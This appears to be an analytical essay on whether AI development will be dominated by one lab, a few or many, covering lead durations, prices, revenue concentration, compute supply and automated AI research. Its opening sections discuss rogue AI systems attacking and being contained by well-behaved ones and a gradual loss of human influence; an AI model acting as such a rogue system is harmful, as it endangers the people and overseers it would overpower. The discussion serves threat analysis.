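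The balance between attack and defence determines how many well-behaved AI systems it takes to contain a rogue one. With 95 well-behaved systems and 5 rogue ones, all with equal resources, 10 defenders are enough if it takes two to stop each attacker. If it takes 30, the defence needs 150 systems and fails. This ratio may differ between kinds of attack. A defender who finds a software flaw can send the repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to make and then has to reach people. Strong computer security is little help if an attacker can use a biological virus instead.

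### What the replies depend on

Supporters of coexistence reply that people could learn from a first mistake, as developers have done by releasing language models, seeing what went wrong and training the next ones differently. But people would have to survive the mistake to learn from it, and that depends on the balance between attack and defence. The argument also works better for sudden failures than for a gradual loss of influence, which may never produce an accident that everyone recognises as a warning.

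The reply that sound AI systems could contain a rogue one depends even more directly on the same balance between attack and defense. Most societies survive criminals because a criminal can usually harm only a few people before others intervene. If one criminal could kill millions in an afternoon, a law-abiding majority would offer much less protection. Containment also requires that enough of the other systems lack the flaw that made the rogue one dangerous.

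A third reply is that law and markets already govern millions of people and companies with conflicting aims, and could govern AI agents too. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider whether general intelligence might first emerge from many narrower agents working together. They propose keeping agents in controlled markets, partly or wholly separate from the ordinary economy, with rules for transactions, records that auditors can check and reputations that agents can lose. An agent that cheated would find fewer partners. In terms of the Price equation, such rules are meant to make restraint increase an agent's fitness.

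Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), distinguishes between tightly restricting what agents can do and letting general-purpose agents operate under "polycentric governance", in which several authorities share control. The report lists failures in how agents interact separately from failures in how people govern them.

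Law and markets depend less on the balance between attack and defence in everyday cases such as fraud, pollution or price-fixing, because a court can act after the harm has occurred. But they ultimately still depend on it, because an agent that can defeat the police has no reason to obey the court. Governments must also want to protect people and be able to keep up with AI-run companies, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will. Kokotajlo suggests letting everyone vote on the values of the few most powerful AI systems. That would spread power even if only ten such systems remained, but developers would need to know how to give an AI the values that people chose.

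Strong defence would solve only some of these problems. It would help contain a rogue system and make it harder for any one company to seize control. But it would also protect a careless developer from rivals who wanted to stop it, and it would not relieve the competitive pressure to replace people with AI.

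## Do leads last? Evidence from models, prices and market shares

Test results, prices and company accounts can show which kind of market is forming. If one company is taking over the market for AI models, its lead and its share of sales should both be growing. If costs leave room for only a few firms, the lead may pass back and forth among them, but newcomers should be rare and the survivors should eventually make a profit. If many developers can coexist, followers should catch up quickly, prices should fall and customers should spread their spending across many developers.

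### How long a model stays in front

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has changed 17 times since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026).

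These figures are for models rather than labs, and a lab that replaces its own best model stays in the lead. The record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that charts the same data. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, OpenAI led from September 2024 to the end of March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it.

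Some of these changes in the lead may have been due only to random error in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 points to o1's 142.7, but the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two scores overlap, as do those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Gemini's two-point lead over o1 equalled only about seven weeks of progress.

There is little sign in these results of any company pulling away from its competitors, although a lab that kept its best model in-house would not appear in them. The results are less useful for judging whether a few firms or many will compete at the frontier. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. In a comparison that includes models from late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

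Open-weight models are about as far behind in at least one important field, finding and exploiting security flaws. In October 2026, the best open model at this, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Grogan therefore overstates the case when he claims that open models "have reached frontier performance", but he may still be right in his more modest claim that they are good enough for most of the work customers want done.

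A lag of six or seven months is close to Goldstein and Salib's estimate of how long a fast follower needs to catch up. It is short enough to limit what the leaders can charge for older models, but in more than three years no follower from outside the United States has taken first place.

### Copying a rival's answers

Distillation helps followers stay close. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it suggests that copying can be cheap. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of Claude's writing at $15 per million tokens, collecting them would have cost about $240,000. Even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

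A follower that relies on distillation must wait for the leader to put its model on sale. If it then takes one month to collect answers and three to train on them, the follower will always be at least four months behind. Four months is also the smallest gap that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, though Chinese labs also do their own research and the match may be a coincidence. Distillation can therefore keep several followers in the market, but a lab can't take the lead through distillation alone.

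### Cheaper answers from costlier labs

Customers can buy last year's performance for a fraction of last year's price. Epoch AI tracked six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a larger collection of prices, estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

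The estimates probably differ partly because one uses the price per million tokens and the other uses the price of running a whole benchmark. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model uses five times as many tokens, the answer costs half as much as before. The price of a finished task is therefore the better guide to what customers pay.

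If the price of matching a new model's performance falls five- to tenfold a year, it drops by 20 to 27 per cent during a typical seven-week lead and by 55 to 68 per cent in six months. A lab that stopped improving its model would soon have to cut its price or lose customers who cared about cost.

Falling prices do not by themselves prove that a market is competitive. *The Price of Progress* attributes them to economic forces, better chips and better methods, and the last two would lower a monopolist's costs too. If customers buy one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price, a monopolist passes on half of any saving in its unit cost. Measuring the effect of competition requires comparing prices with costs, but the labs do not publish the cost of running each model.

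Staying at the frontier has become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic's total computing spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A lab that quadruples its spending every year must therefore be taking a growing share of the world's new chips, unless computing becomes much more expensive. A share that started at 5 per cent and grew 1.6-fold (4/2.5) each year would pass half in five years. Either the labs' spending growth will slow or the leading labs will start to crowd others out.

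The price evidence therefore supports both the many-systems view and the few-firms view, depending on the customer. Customers satisfied with last year's performance can choose among many developers, but those who need the newest model have to buy from one of the few labs that can afford to train it.

### Whether the leaders can pay their way

The leading labs also face some pressure on the prices of their current models. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's amended prospectus, that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, to about $17 billion. If customers had bought just as much without these cuts and discounts, it would have risen by about $6 billion.

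Nolan suggests that Anthropic may be offering discounts because competitors have cut their prices. OpenAI had cut prices aggressively that year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. But some of Anthropic's discounts may be the usual ones for large orders, which even a company with no serious rival might offer.

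In 2026, Anthropic came close to covering its research costs from sales, which no lab could do in an all-out price war. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing it had rented at short notice, which cost much more than under its long-term contracts.

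OpenAI was much further from breaking even. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information from an unnamed source. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, were paying customers. That leaves more than a billion who pay no subscription, though OpenAI has begun to show advertisements.

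In that quarter, revenue from customers covered most of one leading lab's costs and about half of the other's. This fits the view that the market has room for few firms. But young companies often lose money while they grow, and one quarter of results is not enough to tell whether OpenAI's losses come from a lack of room in the market or from its decision to expand quickly.

### Who gets the money

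In August 2025 OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year. Anthropic's rate was $5 billion a year in July, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in revenue and OpenAI earned about $10 billion. This suggests that rivals can overcome whatever advantage a lab gets from a large share of sales.

The comparison is inexact. Anthropic's figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while OpenAI's comes from an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors. The Straits Times also reports that the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past.

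OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, is even less certain. Reports put it at about $70 billion in the autumn, then at $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the revision partly to a change in accounting treatment. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing soon after a quarter in which it had risen by nearly half.

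Anthropic does not lead on every measure. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT in April 2026, even after its use rose by more than 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic earns more because its business customers spend heavily. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that by September, over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 had spent at least $10 million.

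### How concentrated the industry is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, depends heavily on what the shares measure. Suppose five labs each release two models in a year. Each lab has 20 per cent of the models, so the index for models is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one lab earns 80 per cent of the revenue and the others earn 5 per cent each, the index for revenue is 80² + 4 × 5² = 6,500.

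The lowest figure for frontier developers, about 490, is based on the number of models they released in 2025. Akimitsu takes it from Epoch AI's data, in which a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with a hundred million users. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations 68. The figure measures how many organisations can build large models, but it is weak evidence of who can sell them.

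Akimitsu's higher figure of 1,149 comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 its largest provider had 19 per cent of usage, and every other provider had less than 16 per cent. Chinese developers together had about 66 per cent. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare suppliers, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy Claude directly from Anthropic.

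Chinese developers' share of revenue is far smaller. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Adding that tenth to the two American companies' third-quarter revenue gives a total of about $29.7 billion. Anthropic's share would be 57 per cent and OpenAI's 34 per cent, which gives an index of about 4,400.

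| Measure | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and six Chinese firms | Third quarter of 2026 | about 4,400 | 2.3 |
| Models released, by developer's country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The revenue figure is rough, but even if OpenAI and Anthropic had exactly equal revenue once accounting differences were removed, the index would still be about 4,100. A bigger problem is that the calculation omits Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta earn much of their return on AI through search, cloud services and advertising, so their revenue from models is hard to separate. Still, the index would fall below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, only if all the companies other than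 OpenAI and Anthropic together took in more than $19 billion a quarter and that revenue were spread among many small sellers.

The figure for countries has risen from 2,977 in 2023, as American and Chinese developers came to release most of the models. The 2026 value is based on only 23 models, so it could change a lot. The country figure matters most to people who worry about a contest between two states, because it counts all the labs in one country as a single competitor.

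A high concentration index does not prove that a company can raise its prices at will. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers. The index can also understate concentration because it does not account for who owns the firms. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its share offering. If a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google recovers part of the loss through its Anthropic shares.

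On balance, the revenue data suggest that a few firms will hold most of the market. OpenRouter's data suggest that a wider range of AI systems will coexist, at least among customers willing to switch. Neither set of data supports the view that one company has already won.

### Who controls the computing

Most labs depend on computing power that other companies own. Five large cloud and internet companies owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by April 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

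Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that chip ownership is a poor measure of which lab has the most computing available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers. No lab controlled the supply, and a rival with enough money could still rent a large amount of computing.

Much of the future supply of computing power already has a buyer. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts totaling about $637 billion with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business and three smaller suppliers. Some of these suppliers compete with Anthropic but also earn more when it grows. A cloud company can profit from selling to several labs, which gives it a reason to keep more than one in business.

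Further down the supply chain, one firm makes about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to analysts' estimates in Akimitsu's study. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for chip-design software, which has a concentration index of 2,030. Competition in accelerators may be growing. The total computing power of Google's shipments of its own AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

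Concentration is even higher in the markets for some minerals used in chips and power equipment. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths, which gives these markets concentration indexes of 6,241 and 8,100. It also produces about 99 per cent of primary gallium worldwide, for an index of 9,804.

A higher gallium price would hardly affect the labs. If gallium accounted for 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by only 0.1 per cent. But a manufacturer could not make the chip without gallium. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, so a government might end a lab's lead by cutting off a cheap material, even if the lab had a strong position with customers.

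### Joining, leaving and merging

xAI is the clearest case of a newcomer that reached the frontier within two years. It had Elon Musk's money and reputation behind it, and it was the only major company devoted to AI that owned most of the computing it used, according to Epoch AI. It did not stay independent, because SpaceX acquired it in February 2026.

A large company can afford to try again after a bad model that could drive out a small lab. Meta fell behind with its Llama 4 models, which were poorly received in April 2025. It then paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI lab. Inflection and Adept, which had no advertising business like Meta's to fund a second attempt, gave up trying to build frontier models in 2024.

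The usual measure of a merger's effect is the rise in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is 2*ab* when firms with market shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge. Two labs with 20 and 10 per cent would add 400 points by merging. SpaceX's purchase of xAI added nothing, because SpaceX did not sell AI models. Meta's stake in Scale AI did not remove a frontier developer, and neither did Google's July 2025 deal with the coding company Windsurf, in which Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology and hire Windsurf's leaders. These deals mattered mostly because they brought labs money, data and staff, which the index does not measure.

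Stock market investors have funded more than one contender. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, some of it for rockets and satellites, and Anthropic raised even more in November. Before that raise, at the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. A newcomer could train one good model with less, but it might need that much to keep pace for several years. The record of entry and exit therefore points to competition among a few firms, most of them with a rich parent or very patient investors.

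### How easily customers switch

Multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once, makes it easy for customers to move their spending when one supplier gets better or cheaper. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a setting. A bank that has tested one model for months, connected it to its records and trained its staff to use it would lose more by switching.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Anthropic's advantage lies in how companies have built Claude Code, its programming tool, into their systems for testing and releasing software. It cites another source's figure that Claude Code has 54 per cent of enterprise coding. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the difficulty of switching lasts. PitchBook writes for investors and offers this as a judgement, without measuring how many customers have tried to leave.

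Anthropic's accounts show that more than half of its large customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. This is some evidence that its customers will stay, because a customer that takes several products from one supplier usually finds it harder to leave. But Anthropic also warns investors that customers could switch to cheaper models or open-source alternatives, as The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports.

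Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, after allowing for those who spent less or left. This is not proof of loyalty, because retention excludes what the same customers paid Anthropic's rivals. A company that raised its spending on Claude from $100,000 to $900,000 might have raised its spending on OpenAI's models just as much.

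Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue is weak evidence that customers switch easily. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same year, so Anthropic could have overtaken it by winning new spending, without taking any of its customers. While the market grows this fast, the leader can change even if both companies' customers find it hard to leave.

### Evidence that would decide between the views

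The first real test of whether customers will switch developers will come when growth slows. If one lab then halves its prices and its rivals' existing customers move to it within a quarter or two, small developers can hope to win business with a cheaper model. If those customers stay, the labs that signed them up during the boom could keep their positions even after others match their models.

To become the single winner, a lab would need a longer lead than any lab has held since GPT-4. It would have to stay ahead by more than the error in the scores, perhaps for a year or more, while its share of revenue rose. At the recent pace, a year's lead would be about 14 points on Epoch AI's index. The case for a single winner would be stronger still if the leader could pay for its next model from sales while its rivals cut their training budgets because investors had stopped covering their losses.

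If three or four labs each paid for new models out of their own revenue for several years, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's oligopoly, especially if a new model kept its higher price after a rival released an equally good one. If that premium disappeared within weeks of the rival's release, even the leading labs would struggle to recover their training costs, unless those costs began to fall.

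The best evidence that more developers can coexist would be a new lab that reached the frontier without a rich parent company and stayed there for several generations of models, funded by customer revenue.

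## Would automated AI research turn a small lead into a lasting one?

No lab has held the lead for long since GPT-4, but none had automated its research at the time. People who expect a single winner think automated research will widen a lead of a few months until nobody can close it. People who expect coexistence think the other labs will automate too and stay about as far behind as before. The outcome depends on how fast the leader improves, whether it keeps speeding up, and how much its rivals can copy.

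### How far ahead a few months can put a lab

According to Beren, a runaway lead requires the leader's capability to double in much less time than the lag between it and its nearest rival. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower takes the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of *2^(L/d)*. With a four-month lag, that factor is about 1.3 if capability doubles once a year, 2 if it doubles every four months and 16 if it doubles every month.

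If two labs' capabilities double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, however fast that rate is. For example, if both double every month and the follower is four months behind, the leader is 16 times as capable in January and still 16 times as capable in December. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio shrinks. With the same four-month lead, a leader that adds one unit a month has 12 units after a year to the follower's 8, or 1.5 times as many. Three years later it has 48 to the follower's 44, or about 1.09 times as many.

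For the factor to keep rising, growth itself has to speed up. A simple formula for this is *C = 1/(T − t)*, in which capability *C* rises ever faster as the date *t* approaches *T*. The follower's capability is *1/(T + L − t)*, so the leader is ahead by a factor of *1 + L/(T − t)*. With a four-month lag, this gives:

| Months left until *T* | Time the leader's next doubling takes | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
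|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 months | 2 |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 5 |
| ¼ | 4 days | 17 |

Capability cannot become infinite, so growth must stop following the formula before *T*. But a lab whose growth followed it for only 11 months would go from a slight lead to a fivefold one.

So far we have assumed that the follower copies nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that it does as much research as the leader and also copies the leader's work, which shrinks the gap, counted in doublings, at a continuous rate of 25% per month. If it starts 16 times behind, it will be about 3.7 times behind after three months and 1.9 times behind after six.

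If the leader's own research is faster, copying limits the gap without closing it. Suppose the leader's research produces one doubling a month, the follower's produces half a doubling, and copying closes a quarter of the gap each month. The gap then settles at 0.5/0.25 = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4. If greater secrecy cuts the copying rate to a tenth per month, the gap settles at 5 doublings, or a factor of 32. Secrecy can therefore matter as much as research speed. If the leader's growth keeps accelerating, as in the table, copying at a fixed rate will eventually fail to stop the gap from widening.

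"Doubling" has no agreed meaning for a general-purpose model, so researchers usually measure progress in points on an index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady growth in points corresponds to steady doubling in the formulas. At 14 points a year, a lab four months behind trails by a little under 5 points. If every lab doubled its pace and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to over 9 points and then stop growing.

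### What the labs measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of automated research that grades tasks on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the measured work entirely alone.

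ifeng's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded them. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, was using its own product to judge how useful that product was.

Even if the grades are right, they measure who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic has already met this limit, known as Amdahl's law, because human review of code has become a bottleneck there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

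METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks until late October to try to measure how fast its models were improving. METR estimated that they were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

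METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, the pace without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

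METR's result depends on how it analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. But it relied on Anthropic's data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

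Anthropic's own estimates had been below a doubling. Its system cards, the technical reports it issues with new models, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR got a higher figure by including models that Anthropic had not released, so the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

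Anthropic had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. A high figure could attract investors and support Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but a low one would keep the company further from the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI both chose this definition and judged that its system met it. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's next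 goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A lab that has doubled its pace may still be far from self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a lab stopped adding people and chips. Better AI increases the lab's research effort, which leads to more efficient training methods and so to still better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if each round of this process brings a larger proportional improvement than the last, and dies out if the improvements get smaller.

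The condition for a self-sustaining loop is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

*(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1*

The first is the percentage growth in training efficiency for each 1 per cent growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. For the loop to produce another 1 per cent gain, each full point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

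Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in Claude's score actually makes programmers 9 per cent more productive. The score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI had almost no effect on programmers' productivity, and Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent produce about a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, since they were rating their employer's product, so the loop may be even weaker than the 9 per cent estimate implies. The study's lead author works at METR, which also supported it financially, so the study is not fully independent of METR's.

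A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. Let *x* be the product of the three numbers. In a simplified version of the model where *x* stays constant, capability eventually grows *1/(1 − x)* times as fast as it would without the loop. If *x* is 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays there. The 9 per cent estimate puts *x* at about 0.56, which makes progress about 2.3 times as fast. If *x* reaches 1, growth never settles at a steady pace and begins to resemble the growth in the table above. METR's doubling could therefore be the effect of a strong loop that stays below the threshold, or an early stage of runaway growth.

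Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written two months before METR's report, he calculated from public data that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to an *x* of 0.1 to 0.2. In the simplified model, this would mean that the 16-point rise had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, and that the loop sped up progress by at most 25 per cent. METR's central estimate implies a stronger loop, but the low end of its range is compatible with Naam's figures.

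*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on Noahpinion, also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went quickly from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems by combining skill with enormous persistence. The comparison fits less well for AI research whose results are hard to check. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, but checking a new training method may take a large experiment.

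Even if the loop is too weak today, it may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. That result comes from the company that sells the model, but it concerns the kind of judgement that *AI 2027* expected humans to keep supplying after coding was automated.

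### What could slow the leader

AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two stages that each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for the first stage to almost nothing, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the second. Some methods also have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the feedback loop briefly sustains itself and then weakens.

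A shortage of chips for experiments is another possible limit. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks that only a few dozen people may be behind the biggest advances in AI today, while a lab could run millions of AI researchers. But if the lab has enough chips for only a thousand experiments at a time, most of those researchers would be waiting. They could still help by choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. Nobody has measured well how far clever planning can replace computing power, and one attempt, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was inconclusive.

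Some experiments also can't start until others finish. If an advance requires 12 experiments that each take a month and depend on the one before, a million researchers will still need a year.

New methods may also need more computing power to be useful. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals *min(A, T) × T*, where *A* measures the quality of the methods and *T* the computing power used for training. A lab with *T* = 10 and *A* = 10 has a capability of 100. If automated researchers raise *A* to 1,000, the lab's capability stays at 100 until it gets more chips. Real methods are unlikely to depend this heavily on computing power, but a lab whose methods partly depend on it would still have to wait for data centres and power stations.

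Long training runs limit how many generations of models a leader can train during a short lead. A lab with a four-month head start that needs three months to train each model can finish only one before its rival reaches the point where it started. But training may be becoming less of an obstacle. The Indian Express reports that METR learned Anthropic had completed training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026. The runs may have overlapped, so one run could still have taken months. Beren notes that a lab can also improve the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, without retraining it.

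METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic withheld the analysis behind the conclusion.

### What could slow the followers

Anthropic gave a competitive reason for its redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also argued that this would make the dangers of rapid progress worse. Both reasons could be sincere, but either would lead a developer that is ahead to say as little as possible about what works.

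Keeping a model in-house slows followers more than keeping its methods secret. When a lab sells its best model, rivals can distil it and use it for their own research, gaining part of the leader's speed-up. Restricting the model to the leader's staff prevents some of this. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration in METR's report were restricted in this way, so the public record of short leads may understate how far ahead the company was, or omit a rival that was doing the same.

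Releasing a model to a few customers protects less of the lead than keeping it inside the company. Anthropic gave about a dozen named partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, which kept most competitors from querying it at scale but still exposed it to outsiders. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra more widely and restricts its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Rivals can still learn from Astra's answers on most subjects, so the restriction preserves an advantage in cyber attack more than one in AI research.

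If the best open-weight models keep trailing the leading models by six or seven months in hacking, as they did in October 2026, restricting access to a leading model would delay the general availability of similar hacking ability by about that long. The delay could grow if followers had been relying on the leading models' answers to keep up. It could shrink if several labs were close to the same discovery, because one lab can't keep another from using a method they both found independently.

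A lab that withholds its best model earns nothing from it and may be unable to pay for the chips it needs to stay ahead. It can reduce this problem by selling an older model while its researchers use the newest, but only if the older model is still as good as what competitors sell. A lab with a small lead therefore cannot hold back much without losing customers.

Tighter security would slow theft of models and methods, although employees who change jobs would still take ideas with them. Stolen methods may also help a start-up far less than a rival with computing power comparable to the leader's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better methods have multiplied the efficiency of early-stage training by 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over three years, that is a 16-fold gain for the largest developers and a 3.4-fold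 gain for the smallest.

The evidence so far suggests that automated research could widen the gap most between the top few labs and the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large amounts of computing power and are automating research. If their pace doubles at about the same time, neither gains a lasting advantage over the other, but a lab without similar internal models falls further behind each month.

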